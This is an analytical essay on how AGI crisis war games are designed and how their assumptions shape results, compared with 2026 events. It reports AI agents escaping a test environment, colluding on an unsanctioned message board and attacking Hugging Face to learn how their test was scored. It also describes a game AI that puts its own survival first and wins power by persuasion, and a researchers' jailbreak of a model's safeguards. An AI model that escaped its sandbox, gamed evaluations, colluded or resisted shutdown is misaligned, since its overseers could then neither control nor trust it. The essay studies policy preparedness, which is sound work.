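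RAND also made small changes between runs based on earlier groups, and the effect of these is harder to assess. Suppose the first group found the shutdown option confusing and the team then explained it better. Later groups would probably spend more time on shutdowns, and the report could truthfully say that the subject came up every time. Readers would need to see all four versions of the script to judge how much of the agreement between groups the team had accidentally created.

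After the games, RAND's analysts picked from the notes the judgements they considered most critical to players' decisions. The notetakers were listening for missing capabilities and unwritten playbooks, so they were almost bound to find some in a two-hour conversation about a catastrophe. A player who thinks an existing plan would work gives notetakers much less to write down, so this method is unlikely to find that the government is well prepared. Two analysts who did not attend the games could sort the notes separately, and RAND could publish how often they agreed.

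### One set of players, two crises

The International Crisis War Game shows how much a change of scenario can alter players' decisions. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer designed the 580-player series, which Schneider described to the Hoover Institution, to test how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023).

Each group of four to six players forms the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, Other State, over a territory called Gray Region. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in the region, sends in security forces and declares that it now rules there. In scenario 2, it invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players hear that it is considering using them first. For each scenario, the group writes a response plan and chooses from a list of 16 actions. Nobody plays the enemy or adjudicates.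 Players know that scenario 2 does not depend on what they did in scenario 1. The two scenarios together take about three hours.

At nine sites, every group played both scenarios. The table shows how many groups put their nuclear forces on alert, a higher state of readiness.

| Site | Groups | On alert in scenario 1 | On alert in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bergen, Norway | 5 | 2 | 5 |
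| Tufts | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Sandia National Laboratories | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Argentina | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Naval War College | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| MIT | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Stanford | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Online | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 32 (34%) | 77 (81%) |

At Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, alerts rose from 3 of 11 groups to 10 of 11, and in Bergen they rose from 2 of 5 to all 5. Across all sites, the share of groups that used nuclear weapons rose from zero in scenario 1 to 9% in scenario 2.

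The players had good reason to respond differently, since an invasion justifies an alert much more than an uprising does. But with the same players, an organiser who ran only scenario 1 could have reported that about a third of cabinets would go on alert, and one who ran only scenario 2 could have reported four-fifths. Groups always played the milder crisis first, so practice, or a sense that the game was nearly over, may explain part of the rise.

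Who was playing seems to have mattered much less. In scenario 1, 38% of groups with a nuclear expert went on alert, compared with 33% of all groups, and in scenario 2 both figures were 81%. Results in scenario 1 varied widely by site, from no alerts at Tufts to alerts in seven of Argentina's twelve groups. But with so few groups at each site, chance alone would produce a spread at least that wide about a quarter of the time, so the Argentine result is not good evidence about national character.

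Schneider and colleagues also randomly varied the intelligence that groups received. Some groups had a cyber "exploit" that would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had such an exploit against them. Some had both, and some had neither.

All nine groups that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. Many scholars had expected vulnerable countries to strike first, for fear of losing their weapons, but no group with only a vulnerability used them. The nine made up 21% of the groups with only an exploit and 11% of those that also had a vulnerability. About half of all groups had an exploit, so if it made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about 0.5 to the power 9, or one in 500. The result for alerts in scenario 1 is weaker. About 39% of groups with an exploit went on alert, compared with 28%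 of those without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Players with only a vulnerability tended to say it made them more careful with nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted their own would work. But some groups responded by letting junior commanders launch the weapons, or by automating the decision to launch, which makes accidental war more likely.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon extreme. The handout gave it "a high probability of success", although they admit that such a powerful tool is unlikely to exist unless a country has built its command system badly. They reasoned that if even this weapon had no effect on players, a more realistic one would have none either. By that reasoning, a mild vulnerability probably wouldn't provoke a first strike, because an extreme one didn't. But the reasoning doesn't extend to the exploit, which did embolden players,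 because a less reliable exploit might not have done so. In scenario 2, however, just over 30% of the groups without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, so at least some of the overconfidence came from the players and not from the handout.

Designers can also influence play without meaning to. Many groups wrote about the importance of a port in Gray Region, although it appeared only in the players' booklets and no briefer had mentioned it. If an AGI scenario names a particular company or data centre, some players will probably build a policy around it.

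### The rules of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players' moves change what happens next, so the organisers influence the result through rules and rulings as well as the briefing. The game has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart of which advances lead to which. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", the game's version of AGI. All the teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and they can keep their own moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, using dice and each team's scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

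Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw their lessons from 43 games totaling almost 200 hours of play. They group the recurring storylines into twelve themes and describe the game rules that affect most of them. Several themes seem to result from those rules.

| Recurring theme | Rule or ruling that may help produce it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments, which react late | New AI products create ready-made "concerns" for governments to deal with |
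| Elections disrupt American strategy | Dice decide a US election every second turn |
| Somebody breaks an agreement to slow down | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| Washington struggles to nationalise AI companies | Facilitators make American attempts pass extra checks |
| States build up hard and cyber power | These powers count towards winning |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players mostly did not act early, though they could have, which is some evidence about how people behave under pressure. But governments in the game could take only two actions every two years, which made it harder for them to keep up than for a real government with thousands of officials.

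The election rule can make a change of party likely almost by itself. If the dice gave each party an even chance, a game with two elections would have a 75% chance of at least one change, though the facilitators adjust the odds for events in the game. They also report that a change from a Democrat to a Republican tends to end badly for the world, and that even American players struggle to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The bad endings may therefore reflect how players imagine Republicans more than what a Republican administration would do.

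The rule for endings makes a stronger assumption, that each team's risk is independent of the others'. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the last turn. Each then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any of them fails. If each roll succeeds with probability s and n teams roll, the chance of a good ending is sⁿ. When s is 70%, that chance is 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three, so the rule itself makes a race with more teams more dangerous. In reality, the risks would probably be linked, since a safety method that worked for one company might work for its rivals. If they were perfectly linked, the chance would stay at 70% however many teams finished. Nobody can learn from playing the game how closely the risks are linked, because the facilitator has already chosen how the game treats them.

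Other patterns are harder to attribute to the rules. The players running the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually sat together and planned their moves jointly, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. This shows something about what the players, who were mostly from Europe and the United States, believe about China. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team did. This finding is more convincing because many of those players cared about AI safety in their own lives and the question, if anything, pushed them towards caution. However, the rules did reward finishing first.

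The lessons come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators. After 17 of the 43 games, they had filled in a form rating how strongly each of eleven themes had featured. Facilitators who know they will have to rate military threats and espionage are likely to notice them. For the study, a fourth author who had not run any of the games gave each facilitator their old forms to reread. The three wrote down their lessons separately and then sorted them together. This is better than a casual conversation, but people remember dramatic games more easily than dull ones. The frequency of most themes is described in words such as "often" or "in quite a few games", so readers can't tell a pattern in 35 games from one in 12.

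The three facilitators in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They say this meant "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly shared their experiences with each other, so their memories are not independent. At least 39 of the games included people working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

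Running the game also changed the facilitators' views. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if Western countries kept their autonomy. They may have learned something true, but Levine warned that people who spend hours in a scenario start to find it probable, and the facilitators spent far longer in this one than any player did.

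The designers also set the pace of AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, hoping to convince players that progress might be faster than they expected. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate, but the designers learned this by watching real AI systems improve and could not have learned it by running more games.

### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise depends even more on its organisers' forecast. It takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, and the group says it has run it more than 30 times. Play starts in April 2027 of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human, and China has stolen a copy.

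The organisers chose that moment because they consider it the last point at which their scenario is anywhere near a robust prediction. They think that major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated AI research, and that governments "will consider extreme moves" soon afterwards. The game therefore starts from a forecast about governments. Players can't test whether Washington would step in a year earlier, because the scenario assumes it hasn't.

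In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon playing the AI. A member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated, and each half-hour round covered a few months. The AI's abilities grew at the rate in the team's forecast, whatever the players did about other things. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

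Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his, so the AI in the game may be too weak. But the facilitator's rulings can make it too strong by letting it do things no real system could. After a later run, one participant reported that an AI in the game could in effect take over quite early by persuading people, even before it was superhumanly persuasive, but the participant wasn't sure real AIs would be so convincing. Players who expect such rulings will treat every AI adviser as a threat, while others may hand over control without thinking.

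A dice roll can also determine the ending. A game at a conference in late 2024 ended well, and the person playing OpenAI attributed this to the opening roll, which had given the AIs something close to true morality. The player thought a worse roll would have led to disaster.

The participant who worried about persuasion had played two variants of the exercise. In one, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought the humans lost because America had far more computing power and did not want a deal, and China had little to offer it. The group's director thought the Chinese team could have played more boldly. Each variant was run only once, so nobody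 can say who is right, but the organisers' choice of which government would be competent may well have decided the outcome.

Players sometimes introduce ideas that the organisers did not supply. In one run, the AIs were all hostile to human interests, yet they refused to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. Schelling would have recognised this as a move that might never occur to a lone forecaster. The idea is worth investigating even if the rest of the story is unlikely.

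### When a forecast and a game support each other

According to the AI Futures Project, more than a dozen of these exercises, with hundreds of players, informed *AI 2027*. The games now take their starting point and pace from the finished scenario.

Forecasters can reasonably use a game to find gaps in a scenario, fill them, and play again. The reasoning becomes circular when someone counts a game as evidence for an assumption that the organisers put into it. Most runs of the exercise end with superintelligence, but because AI improves on the organisers' schedule, most would end that way whether or not superintelligence is really close. That result should therefore not change a reader's forecast of AI progress.

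It is harder to tell what the games imply about governments. Players in the early runs chose the governments' moves, which is some evidence of how people think governments would behave. If those players often had the president leave decisions to the leading company, and *AI 2027* then included the idea, later players who had read the scenario would find it natural to do the same. Thirty runs could then agree mainly because of what happened in the early ones. Organisers could check for this by recording which players had read the scenario and comparing their moves with everyone else's.

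The influence can also spread between projects. The AI Futures Project thanks Adler among the hundreds of people who reviewed the text of *AI 2027*, so he already knew the game's assumptions when he took part. The same list includes a Matt Chessen, and someone of that name co-wrote the Two Moonshots report with Predd and colleagues at RAND. Similar conclusions from two games are weaker evidence if the people behind them have been reading each other's work, even though reviewing a draft does not mean agreeing with it.

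Real events will soon test part of the forecast, since April 2027 is four months away. If AI progress is then well behind or ahead of the scenario, the group will know that its exercise has been assuming the wrong pace. The players' choices could still be a fair guide to what people would do at the pace they were given.

### Every scenario assumes something

Designers can reply that they have no neutral option. A slow takeoff is as much an assumption as a fast one, and a briefing that left the technology vague would leave players arguing for two hours about what it could do. Adding realism also takes time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried including other kinds of teams in early games and found that teams with neither advanced AI research nor direct power to regulate it had few moves and little effect on the outcome.

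This is a good defence of conditional claims. A game that assumes rogue agents can reasonably support the claim that these officials would look to China if such agents took over factories. A summary that leaves out the assumption misleads readers.

Organisers can also measure how much an assumption matters by changing it in half of their runs and keeping everything else the same. If the change had as large an effect as moving from scenario 1 to scenario 2 in the International Crisis War Game (from 34% to 81%), about 14 groups with each version would usually be enough to detect it, at 5% significance and 80% power. RAND has run enough games for that, but the 52 that Girven counted covered nine scenarios that differ in many ways at once, so they don't show the effect of any single assumption. Subtle effects would take too many games to detect, since even a rise from 28% to 39%, like the one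 for cyber exploits and alerts, would require about 285 groups with each version.

Organisers could have a white cell of outsiders adjudicate moves, so that players need not rely on the facilitator's objectivity. A simpler check would be to send the same move to two outside experts and ask each for the odds of success. If one gives an American attempt to nationalise an AI company a 70% chance and the other gives it 20%, the rest of the game depends largely on which of them adjudicates. At least one should be sceptical of a fast takeoff, because experts who share the designers' views will tend to make the same rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to develop and run their own AI games, so that the lessons can be compared.

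Publishing a game's materials also helps. Schneider and colleagues released their data, facilitator's guide, briefings and results from each site, so other researchers can check whether a difference between sites is more than chance. The AI Futures Project has run at least some games under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what others said but not identify them. That would still allow anonymised transcripts if the players agreed. A transcript of Robot Insurgency would show whether a player proposed calling Beijing before the facilitator or the briefing brought it up.

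## From a recommendation in a game to an act of state

A run of Robot Insurgency ends soon after the players agree on their advice to the president. In a real crisis, the president would have to accept that advice, government lawyers would have to find a law that permits it, the companies that own the machines would have to cooperate, and agencies would have to carry it out in time. Congress, courts, state governments and allies could delay or change it.

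Even advice that nearly every group gives can therefore be a poor guide to what a government does. Suppose a committee recommends a targeted shutdown of data centres 90% of the time, and the president accepts that advice 60% of the time. Suppose also that the order survives a legal challenge in 70% of cases, that companies comply in 70% of those, and that agencies finish the job in time in 60% of what remains. The chance that the committee's advice leads to a shutdown is then

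0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 16%

More runs of the game would help estimate only the first figure. Even if the committee always recommended a shutdown, the result would rise only to 18%. If preparation let agencies finish in time in 90% of cases instead of 60%, the result would rise to 24%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a president orders a shutdown that no committee recommended.

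The legal step can stop even a determined president. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, although he argued that a strike would endanger troops in Korea. A president who tried to take over an AI company could face a similar case.

### Allison's three models

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban Missile Crisis three times, using a different model of government each time.

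Graham Allison's rational actor model treats a government as a single person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best one. On this account, the United States blockaded Cuba because a blockade put pressure on Moscow with less risk of war than an air strike.

The organisational model treats a government as a set of large organisations that mostly do what they have trained to do. It helps explain why Soviet crews built missile sites in Cuba to much the same layout as those at home, with little camouflage, although the operation depended on secrecy. American analysts recognised the layout in aerial photographs. The way the crews built the sites is much easier to explain as their usual procedure than as a deliberate choice by the Soviet government.

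In the governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and ambitions. Kennedy's advisers argued for days about whether to bomb the missiles, and some changed their minds. The blockade was the option that Kennedy and enough of his advisers could support.

Robot Insurgency mostly represents government as a rational actor, because its discussion moves from objectives to options to consequences. It also includes a little governmental politics, because players represent the interests of a post, although Smith and colleagues say players are not bound by those interests. But someone playing the Treasury secretary has no department to face the next morning and can't call the president privately after losing an argument. Players also don't have to choose between intelligence agencies that disagree, because one expert briefs the whole group.

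Agencies' routines hardly feature in the game. RAND writes the options before play starts, and no agency tries to carry one out. All four groups doubted that a shutdown would work, but the game didn't show them how an attempt would go wrong.

Stephen Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), objected that Allison's approach made presidents look weaker than they are, because they appoint the senior officials and decide whom to listen to. Forecasters most need to know about the president if Krasner is right, or about the agencies that would carry out the order if Allison's organisational model is right. Neither the president nor those agencies appear in RAND's games.

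### Export controls in June

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

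Allison's organisational model fits this kind of event well. The department used a tool it already had, and the order's effect depended on how a company checked its users. A committee discussing the same order in a game would probably have assumed it would affect only foreigners, unless somebody from Anthropic had been present.

The episode also suggests that Robot Insurgency's players may have been too pessimistic about the government's ability to shut things down. But they were thinking about infected robots, vehicles and power plants, and a model that runs on its developer's servers is much easier to cut off.

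### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks and had prompted them to attempt advanced ones. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

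Two bills followed on 23 July, days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The other bill would introduce audits and transparency reports for leading developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

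| Date in 2026 | Public response | Closest request from Robot Insurgency's players |
|---|---|---|
| By 23 July | OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible and promises stronger protections for future tests | Rapid attribution of attacks by AI agents |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Targeted shutdowns, in coordination with companies |
| 23 July | A second House bill proposes audits and transparency reports | Faster government analysis of AI models |
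| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | None |

These public steps are not a full account of the response, because federal agencies can investigate or pressure a company without announcing it. President Trump's public position was clear by September, when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that he and some key allies had opposed drastic curbs on AI development. A committee recommending such curbs would have had to overcome that opposition.

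The break-in was far milder than the attack in Robot Insurgency. It killed nobody and targeted a technology company, whereas the game opens with 26 deaths and attacks on power and water systems. The public knew within days whose agents were responsible, while the players had to give their first advice without knowing.

The comparison therefore can't test the players' most important choices. Nobody had to decide whether the break-in was a Chinese act of war, ask Beijing to help lock down networks, or consider electromagnetic pulse weapons. Washington's response to the break-in is consistent both with a government that would do these things after a catastrophe and with one that never would, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the absence of such measures.

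The response does help show whether the gaps players described were real, and the bill's supporters thought one of them was. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guaranteed companies could shut down their most powerful models if the models slipped out of human control. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

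The players wanted more than an off switch for the developer, which may do little against agents already running on other people's computers, as they are in the game's second turn. Some players thought that robots and other machines would need physical switches, in case an attacker had already compromised the software. They also pointed out that many robots may come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. No player represented those manufacturers or the allied governments that regulate them.

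The players also described the problem differently from Congress. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that players asked for, and none of them is explicitly a new legal power. The groups mostly discussed whether a shutdown would work and what it would do to the economy, although two raised civil rights when discussing shutdown switches. The bill's sponsors wanted to settle who could give the order and how to punish a company that disobeyed. That is partly because writing laws is their job, but a cabinet would need to settle these questions too, because an official who knows how to isolate a data centre may still refuse to do it without legal authority.

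California's lawsuit has no equivalent in the game, which covers about a week and gives players only the federal government's point of view. The state sued four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court ruling could change how AI companies run dangerous tests even if Congress passes no law, so a forecaster who considered only a cabinet's options would miss an important source of policy.

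### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. In September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the intelligence report was false.

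Schuler (2026) explains how the error spread in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

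According to CNN, officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation. They discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the interception. They could have made this check of the evidence behind the report much earlier.

The sources were anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the episode could have led to human extinction and that people were too busy worrying about rogue AI to notice. Boarding one ship would still have been several steps from nuclear war. In 1993, American officials wrongly claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none, and the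 accusation caused a diplomatic row. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but it would probably not have led to a catastrophe.

Biddle's argument about where people's attention goes is stronger, and it applies to war games too. No published AGI game appears to model an error that starts with a junior analyst and is passed up the hierarchy. In Two Moonshots, players can doubt whether the Chinese programme will succeed, but the scenario supplies the intelligence reports. Robot Insurgency's players asked for a way to tell an accidental attack by an AI agent from a deliberate one. That would help them interpret somebody else's mistake, but not notice one made by their own staff.

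An error like this can do harm before a cabinet meets. When it does meet, its members usually have no time to check the original evidence and must assume somebody else has. Suppose three reviewers would each catch 80% of serious errors. If they check independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, get past all three. If the second and third trust the first because the report looks finished, 20% get through, 25 times as many. AI tools that write reports in the standard format could increase that trust without making the reports more accurate.

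According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the systems produced. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A fully staffed office would have had more people to work on a common standard, though it might not have caught one analyst's mistake.

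Organisers could build such errors into a game with three teams. A team of analysts would summarise documents with an AI tool that makes a planted mistake, a second team would turn the summary into options, and a third would play the cabinet. The organisers would record who asked to see the original documents and whether a deadline made people less likely to ask. RAND already recruits many analysts, and their role in this game would be close to their own jobs.

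### Talking to Beijing while preparing to stop it

The ship episode came at about the time of the May meeting in Beijing at which the American and Chinese leaders ordered talks about AI. Robot Insurgency's players had asked for a back channel the year before, but the talks hardly count as a successful forecast. The players had said that a channel would help but had not predicted that the president would agree to one. The idea was also not new, since American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, before RAND's series began. And the players wanted a channel specifically for emergencies involving rogue agents, rather than general talks about AI. In August 2026, CNAS was still urging American officials to make sure that AGI was on the agenda.

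The players thought the United States would struggle to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. That is probably true in a week-long emergency. But over a few months, a large government can easily do both, because different parts of it deal with China in different ways. That spring, for example, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship and an American president went to Beijing for talks.

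CNAS recommends a similar mixture. It wants diplomatic channels with China, but also an exercise on stopping China from developing AGI and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. It expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and wants officials to manage it without choosing a side. A Chinese official might see the theft plans as evidence that the talks were insincere, even if different American agencies handled the two.

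A game could explore this with an American diplomatic team, an American military team and a Chinese team that sees what both are doing. Two hours might be enough to show whether the American teams notice that their actions conflict. The Chinese team's reaction would be much weaker evidence of how Beijing would react, especially if Americans played that team.

### Companies with their own plans

OpenAI and Anthropic have been rehearsing the political aftermath of an AI disaster, as Curi reported in October. Officials in a real crisis may therefore have to deal with executives who already know what they want to say.

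In RAND's games, the script determines what an AI company does. A real company would probably know more than the government about its own model, and it could make the first public move. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was strengthening its protections. It may not have rehearsed that response, but a company that had rehearsed could go further. It might offer to pause a model within hours, both to make the public safer and to discourage Congress from forcing it to do more. If officials accepted the offer, they might never debate the mandatory shutdown that a game's players had recommended.

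Companies' rehearsals could make forecasting a little easier if officials knew what was in them, because a firm that has decided in advance when it would withdraw a model is more predictable than one that decides during a crisis. But firms have good reasons to keep their political plans private, and executives can abandon a plan if the crisis differs from the one they rehearsed.

### How games can change what governments do

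Games can change the behaviour they are meant to reveal by giving officials a plan they would not otherwise have had. Smith and colleagues say future runs may ask players to criticise and improve playbooks written in advance. If the government adopted a playbook for targeted shutdowns, a committee in a real crisis would have an option that the 2025 players lacked, and agencies that had practised it.

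If war games led a government to write a plan for AI emergencies, the results of earlier games would be out of date. Suppose that governments order a shutdown in 10% of emergencies when they have no plan and in 40% when they have one. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that a government will have a plan when an emergency occurs should put the probability of a shutdown at 25%. Finding out whether an agency is writing the plan may improve this forecast more than running the game again.

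Games can also give people shared expectations. Many officials and analysts have played a scenario in which a mysterious cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents. In a real attack, they may suspect AI sooner than others would. That could save days if they are right, but if a foreign government is responsible, they might waste time looking for AI agents that don't exist.

Governments have prepared for the wrong crisis before. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government's preparations did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads through people without symptoms. They also note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) involved terrorism,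 which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A series of AGI games could skew a government's plans in the same way if most of its scenarios involved cyberattacks.

There is no good evidence yet that an AGI game has changed what a government did. The kill switch bill and the Beijing talks resemble things players asked for, but both are fairly obvious ideas. Among earlier games, the Sigma games failed to change President Johnson's policy, but Proud Prophet plausibly changed Weinberger's.

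RAND could look for such an effect by putting some officials on a waiting list. It could invite 200 officials, pick half of them at random to play right away, and let the others play a year later. Shortly before the second group's turn, everyone would respond to the same short written crisis scenario, and RAND would check whether their offices had written any new plans. If the first group was quicker to blame AI for an unexplained attack, or its offices had written more new plans, the game would be the most likely reason.

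### Finding missing plans and powers

The best argument for AGI games is that they can reveal what a government is unable to do, even if they don't predict what it will choose. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials who disagree about how likely this is can still ask today who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

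Mengesha and colleagues propose a more systematic way to find such gaps. They consider four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intentional, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. Raters then judge whether a capability applies to each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its likely effectiveness and side effects.

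In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. Existing institutions seemed better able to cope with biological and cyber attacks. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few ratings, these results mainly illustrate the method.

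Players in a game can ask for things without giving anything up, and the method also deals with this weakness in their wish lists. A government can choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm. In the pilot, getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under a rule that counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis, containing AI systems already in use ranked highest, and getting institutions moving fell to almost nothing. Players in Robot Insurgency similarly looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever had attacked, but they didn't have to decide what to give up in return.

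A game is an inexpensive way to find problems that a matrix of ratings can't show. Two departments might argue for an hour about which of them is in charge, much as the European officials debated whether they were facing a national crisis. A plan that seems complete on paper may depend on one person who is on holiday. The two methods work well together because the matrix helps identify which scenarios and powers to examine, and the game tests whether people can use those powers.

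The events of 2026 suggest that organisers could record more about how each recommendation would be carried out. Robot Insurgency's players saw that they could not carry out a targeted shutdown, but they did not ask for the legal authority that House members proposed after the break-in. For each recommendation, a facilitator could ask who would give the order, under which law, which company would have to act, and how long it would take. A government lawyer and someone from an AI company could check the answers. If nobody in the room could answer a question, RAND could send it to the responsible agency and ask a year later whether anyone had found the answer.
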